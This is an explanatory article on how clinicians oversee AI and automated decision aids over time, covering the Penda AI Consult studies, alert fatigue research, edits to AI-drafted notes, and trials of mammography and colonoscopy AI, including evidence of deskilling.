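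The study ended too soon to show whether the improvement would last. Korom and colleagues expected further gains from more coaching, and the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero among the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates. But among those who responded worst to the alerts, the rate began to rise again towards the end of the study, while the coaching was still going on. This could be an early sign of reversion, although a few weeks of data from a small number of clinicians is weak evidence.

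### The randomised trial that followed

A second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended, and ran until 16 July. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

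The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show a clear benefit. The raw results favoured the control arm while the adjusted results favoured AI Consult, probably because the two arms had a different mix of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI arm and only 401 to the control arm.

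The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, as co-author Alastair Denniston notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Clinicians' recorded decisions did improve again. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult.

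This trial was closer to routine use in that Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool. But Penda continued its usual clinical audits, peer review and performance feedback, and many of the clinicians had just been through weeks of coaching. The researchers do not say whether peer champions kept coaching or whether clinicians still received their left-in-red rates, and they give no figures on whether clinicians followed more or fewer alerts as the twelve weeks went on.

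Consultation times are weak evidence that clinicians may have spent less time on alerts once the coaching campaign was over. The median was 11 minutes in both arms, whereas clinicians with the tool had taken about three minutes longer in the earlier study. But the two studies may have measured time differently, and clinicians may simply have become quicker at dealing with alerts.

The earlier study could also have made the tool look less useful in the trial. Unless the new random assignment followed the old one, about half of the control arm had been using AI Consult until a few days before the trial. If those clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, they would have kept treating patients better than clinicians who had never used it, which would have shrunk the difference between the arms.

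### Why the two adherence figures do not match up

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Ignored alerts cannot account for most of the 716 unjustified decisions, because clinicians ignored only 232 alerts. They fully followed another 195, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have involved an alert that the clinician partly followed. Partly following a sound alert was therefore a more common problem than ignoring one.

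The 23.2% and the 20% from the end of the first study do not show that clinicians' behaviour held steady, because the 23.2% is a share of red alerts, while the 20% is a share of all visits, most of which did not begin with a red alert. The methods of assessment also differed, since physicians judged whether a clinician had followed an alert, but the model's rating determined whether a visit was still red.

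Converting the first figure to a share of red visits still doesn't show whether clinicians became better or worse at responding after the first study, or stayed the same. If 35% of visits began in red and 20% ended in red, up to 57% of the visits that began in red stayed that way. In the trial, 23% of alerts stayed red if partly following an alert was always enough to clear the red, and 80% did if it was never enough. The 57% from the first study falls between these two figures.

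### Use after the trials

There appear to be no published figures on how Penda's clinicians have responded to alerts since July 2025. The best available evidence is NPR's summer 2026 interview with Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses AI Consult. A few months earlier, a yellow alert had prompted her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold, and she heard signs of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

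We can't tell from one satisfied user how often her colleagues act on the alerts, and a journalist is more likely to meet an enthusiast than someone who dismisses every alert. Penda may already have better evidence, because its software can calculate the left-in-red rate for any week it runs. Plotting that rate from April 2025 onwards, with the dates of any changes to the coaching or the model, would show much more about whether the improvement lasted.

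## How clinicians' responses to alerts change over months

Hospitals and clinics have logged responses to simpler alerts for much longer than Penda has used AI Consult. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules instead of a language model, but the clinician's job is similar. Response rates fell within months in some places and held steady for more than a year in others.

### How alerts and reminders work

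A medication alert appears while a clinician is prescribing. The software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules, then warns of problems such as an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or an unusual dose. A care reminder usually appears when the clinician opens the patient's record, and suggests something the patient seems to be due for, such as a flu vaccine. Some alerts are pop-ups that block the screen until the clinician responds, while others are lines of text that the clinician can ignore.

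Clinicians override a large share of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a sustained fall in how often people who receive many alerts respond to them appropriately.

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort through, so they miss relevant ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians become habituated to the alert itself, like the students who tuned out app warnings.

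If desensitisation is the cause, responses will fall over the months even if nothing else changes, and a hospital could redesign or retire old alerts. If overload is the cause, responses should stay steady until the hospital adds more alerts or the work becomes more complex, and the remedy is to remove useless alerts. A pilot of a single new alert cannot show the effect of alerts the hospital adds later.

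### A steady decline in responses to clinical-trial alerts

In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) tracked how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to alerts about a clinical trial that needed participants. Their response rate fell by 2.7% "for each advancing time period" but was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade-press report on the research, adds that responses fell from about 50% to 35%, while referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%.

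In later accounts, Health Data Management gives the length of each period as two weeks, and Ancker and colleagues give it as one week. Two weeks fits the results much better. From a starting response rate of 50%, 18 fortnightly falls of 2.7% would leave about 31%, whereas 36 weekly falls would leave about 19%. The 2.7% must also be a relative decline, because losing 2.7 percentage points every fortnight would have left the rate near zero.

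About two thirds of responses led to a referral at the start, but only about a quarter did by the end. Physicians may have started clicking through the alert without considering the trial. Or they may have already referred most of the suitable patients they saw regularly, in which case the alert had largely served its purpose. The response and referral rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

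### Stable acceptance in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They studied 112 clinicians in a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013, a period with about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 medication alerts. To test for desensitisation, they tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the network introduced during the study.

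Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six alerts, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. It probably fell because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

Acceptance of reminders in general was also stable. The median clinician accepted 18.6% of them in both 2010 and the first half of 2013, with a high of 20.9% in between. The number of different reminders in use barely changed over those years, so the overload explanation would also predict stable acceptance. However, the group of clinicians changed from year to year, which could hide a decline among individuals.

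Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw had no clear effect.

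These results come from comparing clinicians with one another, so they do not prove that adding a reminder lowers acceptance. Clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as time pressure.

The test for desensitisation was also fairly weak. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been desensitised when the six new ones were added. They accepted fewer than 1% of medication alerts, so that rate could not have fallen much.

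Monthly figures could also miss a change that happens within days. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One described reading an alert properly the first time, deciding it was irrelevant, and by the next day remembering only that it could be dismissed. If most clinicians do this, acceptance would already be low by the end of the first month and then look stable.

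### A late rise in overrides in Seoul

Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed 2.7 million medication alerts shown to 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul. The data ran from July 2016 to December 2017, beginning in the year the hospital introduced a new record system. Alerts appeared as text beneath the prescription and did not interrupt the doctor. Doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts, meaning they left the order as it was.

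Overrides rose more steeply after month 12, according to a statistical method that detects changes in trend. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. By the end, the rate had probably risen by more than this average. The estimated change in slope was about 1.7 percentage points a month, so if the rate had been level for the first year, it would have been about 10 points higher by month 18. This figure is rough because the confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.0 to 6.3 points a month.

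Staff turnover cannot explain the rise in overrides, because the study included only doctors who prescribed every month. Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year, doctors had become familiar with the system and tired of its alerts. But the number of alerts also increased after about a year, and overrides rose most among doctors who received many alerts, so overload explains the rise at least as well.

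The alerts themselves may also have changed. The supplier updated the rule database every month. Cha and colleagues describe the changes as minor but could not rule out an effect on the results. If an update produced more irrelevant alerts, doctors would have been right to override more of them.

### When other alerts arrive

The best evidence on what happens when a hospital adds alerts comes from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) health system. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed one alert across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians from September 2017 to February 2021. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, and offered options such as adding a diagnosis or recording that treatment had begun. Choosing any option counted as a response.

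Until January 2019, physicians responded to the depression alert in 50% to 60% of visits each month. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then fell gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and before the Covid-19 shutdown, so neither can have started it.

The number of alerts a physician had seen recently mattered more than the number in the current visit. The table shows estimated response rates, adjusted for differences among physicians and among patients.

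| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Response rate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125–333 | 42% |
| 334–720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

By comparison, the rate was 35% in visits with no other alerts and 30% in visits with three or more. This could explain why the decline was gradual, since the new alerts' effect would build up as physicians saw more of them. It also suggests that overload and desensitisation are hard to separate in practice. Physicians may become desensitised to alerts as a whole, so that adding a dozen poor alerts weakens their response to a good one.

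The analysis did not adjust for the date, though. Physicians' recent exposure to alerts rose during the second half of the study, so anything else that reduced responses in that period could account for some of the association.

### What a shorter pilot would have concluded

In each of these settings, a pilot of three or six months could have given a misleading picture of later use.

| Setting | At three months | At six months | Later |
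|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trial alerts | Responses down from 50% to about 42% | Responses down to about 35% | Responses at 35% in week 36 |
| New reminders in New York | No consistent decline | Acceptance of two of the six had been rising | Acceptance of those two slowly declined |
| Medication alerts in Seoul | No change in trend | No change in trend | Overrides 4.9 points higher after month 12 |
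| Depression alert at UCLA | Responses steady at 50–60% | Responses steady at 50–60% | Gradual decline from mid-2019 |

The three- and six-month figures for the clinical-trial alerts are based on the assumption that the response rate fell steadily by 2.7% each fortnight. A three-month pilot would have shown the start of that decline only if someone had plotted the rate over time. The three-month average would have been about 47%, which looks close to the starting rate. A six-month pilot would have lasted until the response rate was close to its final level.

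In Seoul and at UCLA, even a one-year pilot would have ended too early. A longer pilot helps when people tire of an alert from the start, as they seem to have done with the trial alerts, but it helps little when the cause of the decline arrives later, as the extra alerts did at UCLA. A hospital would have to keep measuring clinicians' responses for as long as it used the alert.

### Why more overrides need not mean worse care

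Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts a week and acts on the 40 that are useful. The override rate is 60%. If a software update adds 50 irrelevant alerts and the doctor dismisses them all, the override rate rises to 73%, but patients get the same care as before. The rate would also rise to 73% without the update if the doctor began to ignore 13 of the 40 useful alerts.

Override rates can also fall without any change in how clinicians respond to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. That drop could have occurred even if the pharmacists treated every remaining alert as they had before.

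Measuring how quickly clinicians dismiss alerts would not show whether they consider them either. Many of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said they could recognise familiar alerts at a glance and dismiss them effectively, without feeling fatigued. Some thought an alert could be useful even if they overrode it quickly, because it prompted them to consider a risk. Others described clicking through boxes automatically.

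Some doctors also said that they had broken the habit after changing roles or making a mistake, but that it tended to return. One said that after a long period without an error, the brain becomes "complacent again". If this is common, a short evaluation soon after a serious incident would make oversight look better than it usually is. But Newton and colleagues interviewed a small group of volunteers, so the interviews cannot show how often any of this happens.

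### Measuring alert fatigue

To detect alert fatigue, someone has to judge whether responses were appropriate, as physicians did for AI Consult's red alerts. Few researchers report these judgments. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Only one offered a way to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

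Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. They require a sustained fall because a busy season or another temporary pressure could also lower the rate. They describe the proposal as hypothetical, and nobody has yet tested whether such falls coincide with overload, desensitisation or distrust.

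Measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately would be a clear improvement on override rates, but a single figure for all responses could hide the problem it is meant to detect. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are useful. At first, a doctor acts on 8 of those 10 and correctly dismisses 81 of the 90 irrelevant alerts, so 89% of the responses are appropriate. Later, the doctor dismisses every alert. All 90 dismissals of irrelevant alerts are appropriate, so the score rises to 90% even though the doctor now ignores every useful alert. Evaluators could avoid this by separately reporting the share of useful alerts that clinicians act on.

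Measured alert fatigue also depends on when a hospital sets its baseline. If it does so during a closely supported pilot, an ordinary loss of novelty could look like fatigue. If it waits until clinicians have stopped reading alerts, it would measure no decline. A hospital could partly address this by recording responses to its existing alerts before introducing a new one.

This kind of measurement matters even more for machine-learning alerts, such as those that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A doctor can often check an allergy warning against the patient's record at once, but may not learn for hours whether a prediction of sepsis was right. Five of the reviews that Ray and colleagues examined covered alerts for sepsis or deteriorating patients, and two of those were specifically about AI or machine learning. Those two reported how often clinicians accepted the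 alerts, but none of the five reported whether overrides were appropriate, so a fall in acceptance would be hard to interpret.

### Editing AI drafts

AI tools now also write drafts for clinicians to check, such as replies to patients' messages and notes based on recordings of consultations. This is output checking. How much clinicians edit the drafts is a measure similar to the override rate, and a fall in it is just as ambiguous.

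Clinicians who first used AI-drafted replies to patients edited them heavily. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians in a Dutch hospital over 16 weeks. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept almost none of its text. Only about a quarter of all replies drew substantially on the draft.

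These figures pool all 16 weeks, so they do not show whether clinicians edited more or less over time. The average clinician sent only about nine replies during the study, which is probably too few to form a habit. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues expected clinicians to become faster with practice, but a clinician could also become faster by checking less.

The same difficulty affects studies of AI-written notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI tool to produce 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied the average percentage of words that each physician changed over the whole pilot, but had figures for only 960 individual notes. An average of 20% could come from a physician who always changed a fifth of the words, or from one who began at 35% and ended at 5%.

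Averages across clinicians can also hide large differences between them. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified a small group who made minimal edits and another who edited heavily. Following the same people over time would show whether the minimal editors had worked that way from the start and whether others began to do the same.

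Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 713 passages that clinicians had changed in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. About 40% of the changes involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, with some passages falling into several categories. Changes to tone or expressions of certainty were much rarer. Some edits added detail and others corrected mistakes, so a clinician who stopped editing would probably let factual errors into patients' records.

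The percentage of words changed is a poor guide to whether this is happening. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". In a 300-word note, that correction would alter less than 1% of the words, while rewriting a clumsy but accurate paragraph might alter 20%. The percentage would therefore fall sharply if a clinician stopped polishing the prose, even if they still checked every dose as carefully as before.

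## Mammography and colonoscopy aids in trials and in ordinary practice

In cancer screening, a later diagnosis often shows whether the clinician was right, which edited notes and dismissed alerts cannot do. In 1998, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, now use similar AI on live video. In both fields, early studies found clear benefits, while studies of ordinary practice have often found smaller ones or none.

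These aids raise false alarms, and they can also miss a real growth, which the clinician must then find unaided. A clinician overseeing the software therefore needs to keep searching as if it were not there.

### Early results for mammography software

In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 mammograms read at a community breast centre over a year. The radiologist first made a decision on each mammogram without help, then looked again with the software's marks on the screen. The second look raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, an increase of 19.5%. It also raised the share of women recalled for more tests from 6.5% to 7.7%, which is about 150 more women.

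Test sessions gave similar results. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 old cases, including 31 from women who had been given the all-clear but later developed cancer. With the software, the share of cancers the radiologists identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and their recall rate rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

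Freer and Ulissey's design favoured the software. Radiologists are supposed to use the marks only to add findings, so a second look could hardly reduce the number of cancers found. The design also required radiologists to do a complete unaided reading first. In a busy clinic, a radiologist who knows that the marks are coming may search less carefully before they appear, and a study that adds the software to a full reading would not detect that loss.

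### Results in ordinary practice

*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. NEJM Clinician, a research digest, reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly did not recall, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven facilities. Among 10,000 women without cancer, that would mean 1,280 unnecessary recalls instead of 980. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% with no change in the rate of cancer detection.

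Fenton and colleagues found much less harm in a larger 2011 study of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which had used the software for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell by only half a percentage point and sensitivity did not change. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks, or the seven facilities in the first study may have been unusual. By the time of the 2011 study, radiologists were using the software for almost three quarters of US screening mammograms.

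*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) covers 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, a later paper on training radiologists, cites the study's figures, which appear in the last row of the table.

| | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Specificity without software | Specificity with software |
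|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

The rise in sensitivity in the first row could easily be due to chance. None of the three studies found a clear improvement in sensitivity or specificity.

Radiologists who use the software may differ from those who do not, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with it and some without. These radiologists were less sensitive with the software, with an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that odds ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78% with the software, or between 66% and just under 87% across the confidence interval. Complacency is a plausible cause, since radiologists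 might pay less attention to areas the software has not marked. But the same radiologist may have read with the software at one facility and without it at another, where the patients were different.

None of these studies followed the same radiologists from their first months with the software into later years. Their checking may not have declined at all, and the 2001 result may differ from the later ones because of how Freer and Ulissey measured the benefit or because their centre was unusually careful. Whatever the reason, the early study overstated what an ordinary clinic would gain from buying the software.

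The software may have worked better in a different role. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a 2008 randomised trial, concluded that one radiologist using the software could be an alternative to two radiologists without it.

### The laboratory effect

People sometimes perform worse in tests than in ordinary practice. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory. They also differed less from one another in the clinic, so a laboratory test may exaggerate the gap between good and poor overseers.

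This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which radiologists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary work but only 12% in a test. However, Evans and colleagues chose their cases before the radiologists saw them, while Gur and colleagues started from past clinical readings. Clinics learn about many cancers because a radiologist recalled the woman, so this choice probably favored the clinical readings. Radiologists may also have tried less hard in the laboratory, where nobody's care depended on their readings.

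An organisation therefore can't correct a laboratory result by subtracting a standard amount. A test with many errors may raise the catch rate by making people expect them, while an artificial test may lower it by giving people little reason to care.

### Current AI in mammography

The disappointing results for the older software are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. Older programs searched for patterns that engineers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks. In the test with 19 radiologists, the software marked 82% of the cases without cancer. If it did the same in ordinary screening, about 800 of every 1,000 women would have at least one false mark, while only four or five would have cancer, so radiologists had good reason to ignore most marks. Current systems learn from large collections of mammograms and can score the whole examination for risk, so a clinic can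 use the score to decide how many radiologists should read it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Swedish MASAI trial for about 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI sent lower-risk examinations to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

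The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after an apparently clear mammogram. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI may have prevented some of these cancers or made no difference. Calculating from the percentages and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding about 76 more cancers at screening, some of which might have stayed hidden until the next round or never caused harm. According to Medical Dialogues, Kristina Lång, who worked on the trial, said that following the women through future screening rounds would help show the long-term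 benefits and risks.

Routine screening has also produced favourable evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) studied 463,094 women at 12 German sites. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how well the study adjusted for those choices.

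Both studies measured radiologists and AI together, and neither result shows how often radiologists found a cancer that the AI had missed. Averages over a whole study also cannot show whether radiologists searched as carefully at the end as at the beginning.

### AI polyp detection in trials and in routine use

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a common precancerous polyp). AI detection software draws a box around anything on the video that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one.

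Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review that pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. The detection rate was eight percentage points higher with AI. Results from ordinary practice vary much more than those from trials.

| Setting | Detection rate without AI | Detection rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 44 randomised trials, pooled | 36.7% | 44.7% |
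| Randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Randomised trial at five German outpatient centres | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Three-month trial in routine practice at Stanford | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| 42 US veterans' facilities, before and after AI | 50.7% | 54.9% |

The second row comes from *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024), and the third from *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*. Patel, Mori and colleagues (2024) pooled eight non-randomised studies in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* and found no significant improvement, though they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

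Some of these studies were too small to contradict the trials. With 497 patients in the analysis, the result from the seven hospitals is, by a rough calculation, compatible with anything from an eight-point loss to a nine-point gain. At Stanford, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.56. That interval includes the odds ratio of about 1.39 to which the pooled trials correspond. A larger trial gives stronger evidence that AI does not always help. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports that among 3,213 people who tested positive for blood in their stool, AI made no difference to the adenoma detection rate.

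The best evidence on routine use comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which randomly chose which facilities would receive AI first (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 points at the 42 facilities with AI and fell by 0.7 points at the 97 without it, a difference of 4.9 points (adjusted odds ratio 1.22). AI seems to help in ordinary practice, but less than in the pooled trials.

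Stanford's endoscopy unit stopped using AI after a three-month trial at one site, whereas the veterans' service bought it for every facility. The trial may have led Stanford to give up a useful tool. Some of the Stanford endoscopists interviewed for *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) thought the trial had been too short for them to learn to use the AI well.

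### Why the trials found larger gains

Watkins and colleagues note that experienced endoscopists who also co-wrote the published papers often performed the procedures in the randomised trials. But experience alone probably did not inflate the results. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reports that AI raised the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm from 31.9% to 39.5% among inexperienced endoscopists, but made no significant difference among experienced ones. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that detection in the veterans' study improved at every level of earlier performance. If the choice of endoscopists matters, it may be because researchers who test a tool are especially keen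 to make it work.

Endoscopists can usually see whether the AI is on, so they may search harder in the procedures meant to show its benefit. Patel and colleagues call this "operator bias", according to MDedge, and suggest that endoscopists feel less pressure to demonstrate a benefit in ordinary practice. But endoscopists could also see whether the AI was on in the randomised trials run in everyday practice that found little or no gain, so a lack of blinding does not guarantee a good result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested for this bias more directly by using a sham system for half of their patients. The detection rate was 34% with the real AI and 28% with the sham, so at least some of the benefit comes from the AI itself.

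Endoscopists in ordinary practice may also switch the AI off. The veterans' study measured whether a facility had the AI, because it had no record of whether the AI was used in each procedure. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the study, about three quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. If endoscopists used the AI in 80% of all procedures, an overall gain of 4.9 points would mean a gain of about 6 points when it was on. Non-use could then explain perhaps a third of the gap between this study and the pooled trials. It cannot explain the Norwegian result for experienced endoscopists, who kept the AI on while withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

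Endoscopists might also leave the AI on but ignore it. At Stanford, 57% turned off the sound that accompanied the boxes, and some suggested in interviews that colleagues might have wrongly dismissed boxes as false alarms. General distrust of AI seems unlikely, because more than 80% were enthusiastic about its use in endoscopy both before and after trying it.

The AI also cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows. Endoscopists have to wash the bowel and look behind its folds, and they may do this less thoroughly if they expect the AI to find polyps. Stanford's best-performing endoscopists were more likely than its weakest to suspect that this had happened. Watkins and colleagues found no single explanation for the result. The evidence is consistent with a real but modest benefit that is larger when the people using the AI are trying to prove that it works.

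### Why a short trial would not reveal lost skill

An endoscopist who relies on AI for years may become worse at finding polyps without it. A short trial ends before this can happen, and even a long one could miss it if it measured only how well the endoscopist performs with AI.

Suppose that the AI marks a share *a* of all adenomas, that the endoscopist removes every adenoma it marks, and that the endoscopist finds a share *u* of the rest unaided. Together they find:

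*a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

The table shows what happens among 1,000 adenomas if the AI marks 90% of them and the endoscopist's unaided detection rate falls from 80% to 60%.

| | Before the loss of skill | After the loss of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the endoscopist working alone | 800 | 600 |
| Found by the endoscopist and AI together | 980 | 960 |
| Missed by the AI but caught by the endoscopist | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
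| Missed by both | 20 | 40 |

The endoscopist has lost a quarter of their ability, but the combined result falls by only two percentage points. Missed adenomas double, and if the AI failed, 400 would now go undetected instead of 200. In practice, the adenomas that the AI misses may also be harder for people to see, so the endoscopist would catch a smaller share of them than their unaided performance suggests.

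### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss directly. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures after AI arrived at each centre so that staff could get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

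The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI left the endoscopists less motivated and focused when working without it. They cite an experiment with mammograms in which readers detected less when they expected computer support.

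This could also make AI look better in a trial than it is. After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, so a comparison limited to those months would have shown a gain of almost three percentage points, even though both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. Zhou points out that testing this idea would require checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had already used AI. The Polish figures are also imprecise enough that the differences between 25.3% and each of the other two rates could be due to chance.

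Other changes at the centres could explain some or all of the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to the UK Science Media Centre that the heavier workload might have lowered detection, in a comment included in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The size of the increase is uncertain because each centre contributed between 197 and 201 procedures to the "before" group, which would be a surprising coincidence if these were complete counts of three months' work.

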